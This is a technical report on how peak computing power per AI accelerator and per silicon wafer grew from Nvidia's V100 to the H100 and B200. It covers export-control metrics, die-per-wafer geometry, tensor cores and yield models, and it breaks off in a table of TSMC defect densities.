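# Growth of compute per AI chip and per wafer, from the V100 to Blackwell and after

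## How chips, wafers and computing power convert into one another

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used in AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Since the V100 of 2017, Nvidia has released a new generation roughly every two years, each much faster per chip than the last, so chip counts are a poor guide to computing power. At 16-bit precision, a million A100s (the generation of 2020) have a combined peak of about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second, while a million B200s (which began to ship in volume around the end of 2024) have a peak of about 2.25 × 10²¹, about seven times as much.

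These conversions matter to anyone who wants to measure or limit AI hardware. A production cap that counts chips lets through more computing power every year, and so does one that counts silicon wafers, but at a different pace. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in computing power used for AI training came from more chips, about 27% from better chips, and the rest from longer training runs.

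### From wafer to package

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. A wafer start is one wafer entering production. The factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For most layers, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto one small rectangle, then moves to the next and repeats. The largest rectangle it can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the plate that carries the pattern. A die, the rectangle of silicon that holds one copy of the circuit, can be no larger than this. The die in Nvidia's H100 is 814 mm², or 95% of the limit, so a chip with much more silicon needs several dies.

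A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" once referred to a length on the chip but are now only labels. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, makes the B200 on a process it markets as 4 nm. That process belongs to the 5 nm family, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

After the last layer is added, the manufacturer tests the wafer, saws it into dies and discards the ones that do not work. The working dies go on to packaging. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, which places one or more compute dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base with dense wiring. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory, which is the most expensive component of the chip according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.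 In sales figures, the finished package counts as one chip, however many dies it holds.

In Epoch AI's model, the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator ships and packaging begins about eight weeks before, so many of the chips sold in one quarter come from wafers finished in the previous quarter. By the same model's estimates, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity for their accelerators in 2025, but about 87% of its CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value. This suggests that packaging and memory were scarcer than logic wafers. A cap on all advanced wafers would probably do little to reduce AI chip production, since AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for the wafers they need. An effective cap would have to apply specifically to wafers for AI chips.

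### Units of computing power

The unit of chip speed is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation (such as an addition or multiplication) per second. A chip's speed depends on how many bits, or binary digits, store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less work to multiply. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the FLOP/s. The H100 follows this rule closely, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, according to the accelerator table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*.

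US export rules deal with this trade-off by multiplying speed by bit length. The product is total processing performance, or TPP, and the definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency in the Commerce Department that administers export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip.

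MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The TPP formula multiplies it by 2 because each step (D = A × B + C) contains one multiplication and one addition. 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The rule set its main threshold at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The A100 is just above the threshold, at 312 × 16 = 4,992.

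US export rules still use TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and one of the conditions is a TPP below 21,000. The H200, which has the same compute die as the H100, meets this condition, but the B200 does not. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* uses a performance measure that, like TPP, multiplies speed by bit width.

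Computing power can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speeds for this conversion. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speeds instead seldom matters, because halving the bit length usually doubles peak speed, which leaves the ratio between two chips about the same. The choice does matter for old chips such as the V100, whose matrix units have no 8-bit mode, so a comparison that starts with the V100 in 2017 has to use 16 bits.

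| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | TPP at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| B200 (standard server board) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 2.3 |

### The two conversions

Two identities connect silicon to computing power:

compute per wafer = gross dies per wafer × yield × FLOP/s per die

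compute per chip = FLOP/s per die × dies per chip

Gross dies are all the complete dies on a wafer, working or not. WikiChip's *Yield* defines yield as the fraction of these that the manufacturer does not discard, so it includes dies that the designer sells with faulty parts switched off. Epoch AI estimates yield at 50 to 85% on advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. Packaging destroys a few more dies, because a failed attempt ruins both the die and the memory packaged with it. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of packages survive in the mature version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer in the newer version that Blackwell chips such as the B200 need.

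FLOP/s per die appears in both identities, so a faster die of the same size raises both results equally. Everything else can pull them apart. Dividing the second identity by the first shows how:

compute per chip = compute per wafer × wafers per chip,

where wafers per chip is the fraction of a wafer that each chip uses up. When that fraction grows, chips improve faster than wafers do. When it shrinks, the reverse holds. Someone who reads a growth rate off a list of chips and applies it to wafers has assumed that the fraction stayed constant, and from the H100 to the B200, with its two large dies, it did not.

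The 2023 export rule includes measures similar to compute per chip and compute per wafer. TPP measures the whole chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security also defined performance density as TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made on nodes with non-planar transistors. Adding a second identical die to the package doubles TPP but doesn't change performance density. Performance density is close to compute per wafer, but it doesn't account for yield or for silicon lost at the wafer's edge.

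Chip shipments and their total computing power can grow at different rates, even from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. The computing power in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. It grew faster than the chip count because the mix had shifted to stronger models, which made the average TPU shipped about a fifth more powerful.

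### How many dies fit on a wafer

The crudest estimate of gross dies, wafer area divided by die area, is too high. The University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process* points out that it ignores the border of the wafer, where no whole die fits because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. For a 300 mm wafer, which has an area of 70,686 mm², and a die of 814 mm², the division gives about 87 dies.

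A correction follows from a little geometry. Take a square die of area S. The distance from its centre to a corner is half the diagonal, or √(S/2). If the centre lies at least that far from the rim, the whole die is on the wafer, whichever way it is turned. On a wafer of diameter d, the centres of these safe dies fill a smaller circle of radius d/2 − √(S/2). Each die takes up an area S, so their number is about

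π(d/2 − √(S/2))² / S = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S) + π/2.

The last term is only about one and a half dies, and the usual formula drops it:

**gross dies = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)**

The first term is again the wafer's area divided by the area of a die. The second is the loss at the edge, which equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a die.

For the 814 mm² die, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4 = 63.4, or about 63 dies. For a 400 mm² die, it gives 176.7 − 33.3 = 143.4, or about 143. Halving the area more than doubles the count because less of the wafer is lost at the edge. The share lost is 2√(2S)/d, or 27% for the large die and 19% for the small one. This silicon goes through every production step at full cost but ends up as fragments of dies.

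Real counts differ slightly from these. Factories cannot use the outermost strip of the wafer, and the 3 mm edge loss that Epoch AI assumes reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm and the counts to about 60 and 137. Sawing also requires lanes between the dies, and the calculator from the analysis firm TechInsights takes their width as an input. Dies are also seldom exactly square. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several such formulas with exact counts for different areas and aspect ratios, and gave coefficients that make them accurate enough. AnySilicon, a trade site with a die calculator, recommends getting the final number from the foundry. For growth rates, an error of three dies in 63 hardly matters, because it is nearly the same for every large die and mostly cancels when one generation is divided by another.

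At an illustrative yield of 70%, a wafer of 814 mm² dies produces 44 working dies. At the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s per die, that is 43.5 quadrillion FLOP/s per wafer. Putting two of these dies in each package doubles compute per chip to 1,978 trillion FLOP/s but halves the number of chips per wafer to 22, so compute per wafer stays the same. A cap on the number of chips would therefore allow twice as much computing power as before, while a cap on the number of wafers would allow the same amount.

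Compute per chip and compute per wafer can move in opposite directions. If a designer shrinks the die to 400 mm², keeps the same performance per square millimetre and sells each die as one chip, compute per chip falls by half, to about 486 trillion FLOP/s. But at the same yield the wafer now gives 100 good dies, and compute per wafer rises by 12%, to 48.6 quadrillion FLOP/s, because less silicon is wasted at the wafer's edge. The smaller die would probably also have a better yield, which would raise compute per wafer further.

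By the same arithmetic, AI chips need little silicon compared with TSMC's output. A million single-die chips the size of an H100 take about 23,000 wafers, assuming 70% die yield and 97% packaging yield. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers of the 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

### Peak speed, usable speed and the choice of yardstick

All of these are peak figures, the maximum speeds on manufacturers' data sheets, which Epoch AI's hardware database of more than 180 accelerators also relies on. Usable FLOP/s, the rate that a chip sustains on a real workload, is lower because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for memory or for other chips. The H200 has the same peak as the H100, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35, so it can run up to 43% faster on a task limited only by memory speed. The difference between peak and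 usable computing power can also be large across the whole stock of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents, on an index that includes memory and links between chips, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. Peak figures can also overstate a chip's usefulness if they are for number formats that developers rarely use. When it wrote, IFP, a think tank in Washington, saw no evidence that developers were using Blackwell's low-precision formats at scale, though it thought some might in 2026. Peak is still the better measure for a cap because anyone can look it up for every chip, while usable speed changes with the software and the task.

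From here on, our main measure of computing power is peak dense 16-bit throughput. We also give the 8-bit peak where it changes the answer. Dense figures exclude the doubling that Nvidia claims for sparse matrices, in which two of every four numbers are zero and the hardware skips them.

Comparing chips at different number formats greatly overstates growth. From the A100 to the H100, the dense 16-bit peak rose from 312 to 989 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 3.2. Comparing the A100 at 16 bits with the H100 at 8 bits raises the factor to 6.3, and also counting sparsity for the H100 alone raises it to 12.7. The two chips first shipped in volume about two and a half years apart, so these correspond to annual growth factors of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.8. Projecting a mixed-format rate forward is even more misleading, because it assumes that formats will keep shrinking. Common formats have already gone from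 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

Estimates of annual growth depend on how chips are dated. Nvidia tends to announce a chip months before customers can get it in quantity, and a 3.2-fold increase works out to 78% a year over two years but only 59% a year over two and a half. This report therefore dates each chip from its first volume shipments, which is also when it would begin to count against a cap.

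## From the V100 to the H100, 2017 to 2022: where the gain per chip came from

Between 2017 and 2022 Nvidia raised the peak dense 16-bit throughput of its flagship accelerator from 125 to 989 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 7.9. The V100, A100 and H100 each have a single compute die of almost the same area, so the gain did not come from more silicon per chip. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 because they are packed more densely. Its peak throughput per transistor is also about 2.1 times as high, because its clock is faster and its design does more matrix arithmetic per transistor in each clock cycle.

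### Three generations on the same area of silicon

Nvidia (2017) advertised 120 trillion operations per second for deep learning when it announced the V100 in May 2017. Its white paper on the chip that August (Nvidia, 2017) gave the peak as 125 trillion. TSMC made the die on a 12 nm process customised for Nvidia, with 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm², or 95% of the reticle limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* described the V100 as the largest GPU that Nvidia could practically make. The die of its predecessor, the P100, measures 610 mm².

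The V100's 12 nm process was barely denser than the P100's 16 nm process: the V100 has 25.9 million transistors per square millimetre and the P100 has 25.1 million. Nearly all of the V100's additional transistors therefore came from its larger die. Nvidia could not repeat that increase in area because the die was already so close to the reticle limit.

The A100 followed in 2020, with 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², made on TSMC's 7 nm process (Nvidia, 2020). Its density was 65.6 million transistors per square millimetre, about 2.5 times that of the V100. Peak compute also rose by a factor of 2.5, to 312 trillion FLOP/s. The clock was slower than the V100's, while the power limit rose from 300 to 400 watts.

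For the H100, Nvidia moved to 4N, a customised TSMC process in the 5 nm family. The die shrank slightly, to 814 mm², and holds 80 billion transistors. Density rose only 1.5 times over the A100, but peak operations per second more than tripled. Nvidia's H100 white paper gave a preliminary peak of 1,000 trillion, so that figure still appears in comparisons, but the shipped chip reaches 989 trillion. The H100 data sheet lists the doubled figures for sparse matrices and gives the dense ones only through a footnote.

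Each of the three dies consists mostly of copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM), which has its own arithmetic units, scheduling circuits and local memory. Nvidia switches off some of the SMs on every chip, which lets it sell dies with a few defects.

| | V100 SXM2 | A100 SXM | H100 SXM | H100 ÷ V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4N (5 nm family) | |
| Die area, mm² | 815 | 826 | 814 | 1.0 |
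| Transistors, billion | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 3.8 |
| SMs in use, of those on the die | 80 of 84 | 108 of 128 | 132 of 144 | 1.65 |
| 16-bit multiply-adds per SM per clock cycle | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Clock, MHz | 1,530 | 1,410 | 1,830 | 1.2 |
| Power limit, W | 300 | 400 | 700 | 2.3 |
| Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 989 | 7.9 |
| Dense 8-bit peak, trillion operations/s | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 32 |

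The 16-bit peaks follow from the rows above them:

peak FLOP/s = SMs × multiply-adds per SM per cycle × 2 × clock

For the V100, this is 80 × 512 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion. The H100's clock in the table comes from working the same formula backwards from its peak of 989 trillion.

Because the dies are so similar in area, the number that fit on a wafer hardly changed. The formula for gross dies gives 63.4 for the V100, 62.4 for the A100 and 63.5 for the H100. Before yield losses, the combined peak of the dies on a wafer is 7.9 quadrillion FLOP/s for the V100, 19.5 quadrillion for the A100 and 62.8 quadrillion for the H100. The increase from V100 to H100 is a factor of 7.9, the same as the increase per chip. At equal yields, the total compute allowed under a fixed cap on wafers would have grown at the same rate as under a fixed cap on chips.

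### How tensor cores raise throughput

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which consists of many multiply-add steps. An ordinary GPU core does these steps one at a time. For each step, the chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers from local storage, which together use far more energy than the arithmetic.

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a keynote at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) said that a 16-bit multiply-add takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The overhead of fetching and decoding the instruction and reading its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, which is 20 times as much.

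The tensor core, which Nvidia introduced with the V100, spreads that overhead over many steps. It computes D = A × B + C, where all four are 4 × 4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in D is a sum of four products plus an entry of C, so the operation contains 64 multiply-adds. A V100 tensor core completes all 64 in one clock cycle. The numbers in A and B have 16 bits, but the core can add up the products in 32 bits, which limits rounding errors. Programs multiply larger matrices by combining many of these small multiplications.

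On Dally's figures, a 16-bit matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and still only 30 for overhead. If it does 64 multiply-adds, as a V100 tensor core does per cycle, the total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 to about 2.2 picojoules, a factor of 14. These energies are for a 45 nm process, much older than any of the chips here, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values. (Dally lists the overhead of the matrix instruction as 22%, which is roughly its share of the total. As a ratio to the arithmetic, the measure that gives 20 times for the single multiply-add, it is 27%.)

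Saving energy raises throughput because power and heat limit how many circuits a chip can run at once. The V100 has the same 300 W limit as the P100, but its peak training throughput is 12 times as high. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018), a set of Nvidia slides, shows that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is only 1.5 times as fast on the V100. Part of the twelvefold gain comes from switching from 32-bit numbers on the P100 to 16-bit numbers on the V100. With 16-bit numbers on both, the gain is about sixfold. In Nvidia's own tests, large matrix multiplications with 16-bit inputs on the V100 ran a little over nine times as fast as those with 32-bit inputs on the P100, so most of the theoretical gain was usable.

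Nvidia then made the tensor cores wider. A V100 SM has eight cores with 64 multiply-adds per cycle each, an A100 SM has four with 256, and an H100 SM has four with 512. A wider core can use each number it reads in more multiply-adds. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but has only 2n² input numbers, so the multiply-adds per input grow with n, from two for 4 × 4 matrices to four for 8 × 8. Nvidia says that the A100's cores share inputs better and that the H100's save up to 30% of the power needed to deliver them. In 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, one matrix instruction on the A100 replaces eight instructions on the V100.

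Widening the tensor cores could not repeat the jump of 2017. Once overhead is down to 30 out of 140 picojoules, removing the rest would allow only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic for the same energy. A wider core also needs more transistors for its additional multipliers. A growth series that begins with the P100 rather than the V100 includes the introduction of tensor cores, a sixfold step at 16 bits that projections should not assume will recur.

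### Splitting the factor of 7.9

The rows of the table already give one decomposition: 1.65 times the SMs, 4 times the arithmetic per SM and 1.2 times the clock. It describes the design accurately but says little about causes, because extra SMs and wider tensor cores both use up transistors. It is more useful to separate the supply of transistors from what the designers did with them:

7.9 ≈ 3.8 (transistors) × 1.2 (clock) × 1.74 (multiply-adds per transistor per cycle)

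The product of the last two is the 2.1 times per transistor.

**Transistors.** Smaller transistors allow more multipliers to fit in the same area. From the V100 to the H100, the number of transistors per chip increased by a factor of 3.8, all of it from higher density because the die did not grow. The increase was 2.5 times from the V100 to the A100 and 1.5 times from the A100 to the H100. Under the usual form of Moore's law, the count doubles every two years, which would have meant a 5.7-fold increase over about five years, well above the actual figure.

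Clock speed fell 8% from the V100 to the A100, then rose about 30% with the H100. Nvidia attributes the H100's higher frequency to the 4N process.

**Arithmetic per transistor.** For every billion transistors on the die, the V100 does about 1,940 multiply-adds per cycle, the A100 2,040 and the H100 3,380, so nearly all of the improvement came with the H100. The A100's figure is low partly because Nvidia switched off 16% of its SMs, compared with 5% on the V100 and 8% on the H100. With every SM running, the figures would be about 2,040 for the V100, 2,420 for the A100 and 3,690 for the H100. The A100 also has 40 megabytes of level-2 cache (memory on the die itself), compared with 6 on the V100, and its tensor cores handle 64-bit numbers. Both features take up transistors without adding to the 16-bit peak.

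Peak throughput for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose 4.3 times, from 15.7 trillion FLOP/s on the V100 to about 67 trillion on the H100. This is close to the 4.5 times that the increases in transistor count and clock speed alone would give. Matrix arithmetic grew almost twice as much, probably because Nvidia gave tensor cores a larger share of the die and made them more compact. Neither change can continue indefinitely, because the die must also hold caches, schedulers and connections to memory.

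The power limit is not in the formula for peak performance, but it limits how many circuits can switch at once and how fast. The 7.9-fold gain in peak FLOP/s is the product of a 2.3-fold increase in power and a 3.4-fold increase in FLOP/s per watt. An H100 held to 300 W, less than half its usual limit, would lose a much smaller share of its performance than of its power, because the last increments of clock speed use a disproportionate amount of power. Nvidia reports that a V100 at 50 to 60% of its power limit can still reach 75 to 85% of its maximum performance.

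The H100 also comes on a PCIe board, a card for standard servers, with a limit of 350 W. This version has fewer active SMs and slower memory than the 700 W version. Across ten applications, Nvidia measured 65% of the 700 W version's performance at half the power. In the preliminary specifications, the PCIe board had 80% of the 700 W version's 16-bit peak. If Nvidia had sold only the PCIe board, the gain in peak over the V100 would have been roughly sixfold, so the higher power limit made a moderate contribution. Under a cap on the number of chips, each version would count as one chip.

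**Number formats.** Shorter numbers account for none of the 7.9-fold gain, because both chips are compared at 16 bits. Shorter multipliers do take less area and energy. In Dally's figures, again for 45 nm, a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes 1,640 square micrometres and 1.1 picojoules per operation, while a 32-bit one takes 7,700 and 3.7. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100, along with software that chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer of a neural network. For a model that can run at 8 bits, moving from 16-bit work on a V100 to 8-bit work on an H100 raises the peak about 16 times. The table's 32-fold gain at 8 bits is less meaningful, because the V100's 8-bit peak comes from ordinary cores.

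In its summary of the H100, Nvidia gives the chip "approximately 6x" the compute of the A100, but this includes a doubling from the switch to an 8-bit format. The other factors are 22% more SMs, tensor cores twice as fast and a clock about 1.3 times as fast, which together give a gain of 3.2x.

Real training speeds rose by a similar amount. Dally showed results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which H100s trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as A100s had two and a half years earlier. But software improvements alone had made the same A100s up to 2.5 times as fast in that period. Dividing 6.7 by 2.5 gives a speedup of about 2.7 times from the new chip. This estimate is rough because the two maxima may come from different models. Memory bandwidth, which grew more slowly than peak speed, probably limited the speedup on some models.

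### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

In the same keynote, Dally presented a much larger gain and gave process technology a much smaller part in it. His chart begins in 2012 with the K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion. He was measuring inference, the running of a trained model, and used the fastest suitable number format on each chip, including the doubling for sparsity where the chip supports it. He split the thousandfold gain into four factors:

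1,000 = 16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity)

The complex instructions are mainly the matrix instructions that tensor cores carry out. StatNano (2023) quotes him from the talk: "By and large, the biggest gain we got was from better number representation." *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own write-up of the talk, adds that the move from 28 nm to 5 nm accounted for only the factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, that is 13% of the total. By the same method, transistor density accounts for 64% of the gain from the V100 to the H100 at 16 bits.

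Some of this difference comes from the period covered and the number formats used. Dally's chart shows a 32-fold gain up to the V100, at 125 trillion, and another 32-fold gain after it. The later gain is the product of a doubling for 8-bit numbers, a doubling for sparsity and the eightfold rise in dense 16-bit peak. The earlier gain includes the move from 32 to 16 bits and the introduction of tensor cores.

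The rest is probably a matter of definition. Nvidia's K40, a close relative of the K20X on the same 28 nm process, has 7.1 billion transistors on 551 mm². The H100 has 11 times as many transistors and is 7.6 times as dense, so Dally's factor of 2.5 for process cannot measure the growth in transistor count. It more likely reflects the speed and energy use of individual circuits. In his list, a tensor core would count as a gain from instructions even if a new process made its transistors available.

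The distinction matters for forecasting a cap. Transistor counts are a better guide than Dally's list to how the dense 16-bit peak would have grown without new process nodes, because the wider tensor cores of the A100 and H100 could not have fitted on a V100-sized die at 12 nm. By transistor count, Nvidia would have missed most of the gain, whereas Dally's list, taken at face value, suggests that chips would have improved almost as fast.

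*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends Dally's earlier list to the B200, for a total gain of 5,000 times in 12 years. The factors are 32 for number formats (now down to 4 bits), 3 for process, and the same as before for instructions and sparsity. Dally also added a factor of 2 for die size, because the B200 has two large dies. No such doubling occurred between the V100 and the H100.

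### Moore's law, Huang's law and gains available only once

For decades, chip designers could rely on Dennard scaling as well as Moore's law. Smaller transistors also ran faster and used less power, so a square millimetre of chip produced about the same heat as before, a pattern that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. This had stopped being true long before the V100. From the V100 to the H100, the power limit per square millimetre of die rose from 0.37 to 0.86 watts.

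Nvidia presented its progress as an escape from these limits. In its V100 launch statement, which Wccftech reproduces, the company said the chip had five times the peak performance of the previous generation and claimed to have beaten Moore's law by a factor of four. According to Merritt, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* then coined the term "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and a *Wall Street Journal* column popularized it. A thousandfold gain in ten years means a doubling every year.

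Growth is slower when the number format is held fixed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that peak 32-bit performance across 47 accelerators had doubled every 2.3 years, close to Moore's law. Tensor cores and shorter formats added a jump to this trend. Sixteen-bit tensor arithmetic was on average about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. Huang's law includes both the steady trend and such jumps, so it can hold only as long as designers find new jumps of similar size.

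By 2022, several of these sources of gain were exhausted or nearly so. The V100's die was a third larger than its predecessor's, but the reticle limit prevented further enlargement. The first tensor cores had removed most of the instruction overhead. Number formats were already down to 8 bits and could be halved only a few more times. Sparsity in its existing form gave one doubling, mainly for inference, since Nvidia described faster training with sparse matrices as a subject of active research in 2020. Power limits could still rise, but with more cooling and diminishing returns. Transistor density was the only source of gain that each new process node renewed, though it increased much less from the A100 to the H100 than from the V100 to the A100.

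Dally was more optimistic. In 2023 he expected further gains from logarithmic number formats, scaling small groups of numbers separately so that fewer bits suffice, sparser models, and better memory and communication circuits. A year later he estimated that sparsity, number formats and lower-energy data movement could together improve hardware efficiency by another factor of ten. Of these, only lower-energy data movement could substantially raise the dense 16-bit peak, by freeing power for arithmetic.

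## Yield on 7 nm and 5 nm wafers, and how it improves after launch

Peak computing power per wafer rose 7.9-fold from the V100 to the H100 if both chips had the same yield. But foundries keep removing sources of defects long after they start production on a process node, so a wafer gives more good dies late in a node's life than at the start. This improvement increases the computing power that can be made under a cap on wafers, even without better chip designs, but makes almost no difference under a cap on chips, because failed dies don't count toward it.

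Yield on Nvidia's GPUs probably improves only slightly after launch, by roughly 3 to 7% a year. Nvidia can sell dies with faults, and the A100 and H100 both launched about two years after TSMC began volume production on their nodes, when most of the improvement was over.

### Why large dies fail more often

A stray particle or a flaw in the printed pattern can break a circuit. The defect density, D0, is the average number of circuit-breaking defects per square centimetre. At a D0 of 0.1, a 300 mm wafer has about 71 such defects. If the wafer holds 640 phone-sized dies of 100 mm², the defects can spoil at most 11% of them. If it holds 63 dies the size of the H100's, each die has almost one defect on average.

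The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall independently and evenly over the wafer. Divide a die of area A into n tiny patches, each with a chance A·D0/n of containing a defect. The chance that all the patches are clean is (1 − A·D0/n)ⁿ, which approaches an exponential as n grows:

**Poisson yield = e^(−A·D0)**

The H100 die is 814 mm², or 8.14 cm², so a D0 of 0.2 per cm² gives a yield of e^(−1.63), or 20%. Halving D0 to 0.1 raises the yield to e^(−0.81), or 44%, and increases the number of perfect dies per wafer from 12 to 28.

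Real defects tend to cluster. One part of a wafer, or one bad batch, may have many while the rest has few. For a given average, clustering raises yield, since several defects on one die spoil only that die. Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary between 0 and 2·D0, with values near D0 the most common (a triangular distribution). Averaging the Poisson yield over that distribution gives

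**Murphy yield = ((1 − e^(−A·D0)) / (A·D0))²**

The negative binomial model uses a gamma distribution instead, which has an adjustable parameter α:

**negative binomial yield = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)**

A small α means strong clustering. As α grows, the clustering weakens and the formula approaches the Poisson formula. Engineers fit α to data from their own factory, so the value of 2 below is only an illustration.

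| Fault-free yield, 814 mm² die | D0 = 0.2 | D0 = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 20% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| Murphy | 24% | 47% | 1.9 times |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 30% | 51% | 1.7 times |

The models' estimates differ most when defects are common. In all three, halving the defect density increases the number of defect-free large dies by at least two-thirds. For a 100 mm² die, the same improvement adds only about 10% under the Poisson model.

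### Selling dies that have faults

Nvidia can use imperfect dies because every chip has spare streaming multiprocessors (SMs): 4 of 84 on the V100, 20 of 128 on the A100 and 12 of 144 on the H100 SXM. The Next Platform's *Nvidia's Tesla Volta GPU Is The Beast Of The Datacenter* gave higher yield as the reason for the V100's four spares.

The H100 die has spare cache and memory controllers as well as spare SMs. According to NVIDIA (2022), the SXM version uses 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of level-2 cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. NVIDIA's description of the A100 shows that it also has two controllers switched off, along with a whole cluster of 16 SMs. Switching off an entire cluster reduces performance a lot, but it lets Nvidia sell a die with a defect in the circuits that the cluster's SMs share. The PCIe version of the H100 needs only 114 working SMs, so Nvidia can use dies that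 have too few for the SXM version, which needs 132.

A rough calculation shows how much this salvage matters. Suppose that Nvidia can switch off whatever a defect breaks on a share r of the die, while a defect anywhere else ruins it. As long as the spares do not run out, a die is sellable whenever the rest of it is clean:

**sellable yield ≈ e^(−(1 − r)·A·D0)**

An H100 die almost never has more defective SMs than it can spare. Its SMs come in pairs, and the SXM version uses 66 of the 72 pairs. At a D0 of 0.2, the average die has 1.6 defects. Even if 80% of them fall on SMs, fewer than one die in a thousand has more than six broken pairs. The V100 has only four spare SMs. With an average of one defect per die in the SMs, 0.4% of its dies would have more than four. If Nvidia has to switch off SMs in pairs there too, two defects can use up the spares, and about 8% of dies would have more than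 two.

Nvidia does not publish r, the share of defects that a chip can tolerate and still be sold. SMs cover most of the die and parts of the cache are replaceable, so 60 to 80% seems a reasonable guess. If r is 60%, the sellable yield of an H100-sized die is 52% at a D0 of 0.2 defects per cm² and 72% at 0.1. If r is 80%, those yields rise to 72% and 85%.

At a D0 of 0.1, only 44% of dies are perfect, but Nvidia could sell 72 to 85% of them. Each die sold would have 8% of its SMs switched off, but the wafer would still provide 1.5 to 1.8 times as many working SMs as it would if Nvidia sold only perfect dies with every SM switched on.

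Salvage also makes later improvements less valuable, because many of the dies that would become perfect with fewer defects were already sellable. Halving D0 from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of perfect dies by 2.3, but it increases the number of sellable dies by only 18% (at r = 80%) to 38% (at r = 60%). With clustered defects and an α of 2, the gain in sellable dies falls to between 16 and 30%.

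### TSMC's published defect densities

TSMC charts its defect densities at yearly symposiums, aligning the nodes by quarters before or after the start of mass production, but it has released few actual values. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reported 0.09 defects per square centimetre for the 7 nm node, N7, three quarters after mass production began. N5, the first 5 nm node, had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, the year it entered production, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter.

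| Node | Volume production from | Defect density, according to TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | 0.09 per cm² after three quarters |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.10 to 0.11 per cm² in August 2020; lower than N7 at the same age |
| N3E (second 3 nm version) | fourth quarter of 2023 | about equal to N5 at the same age |
| N2 | fourth quarter of 2025 | lower than N3, N5 and N7 two quarters before mass production |

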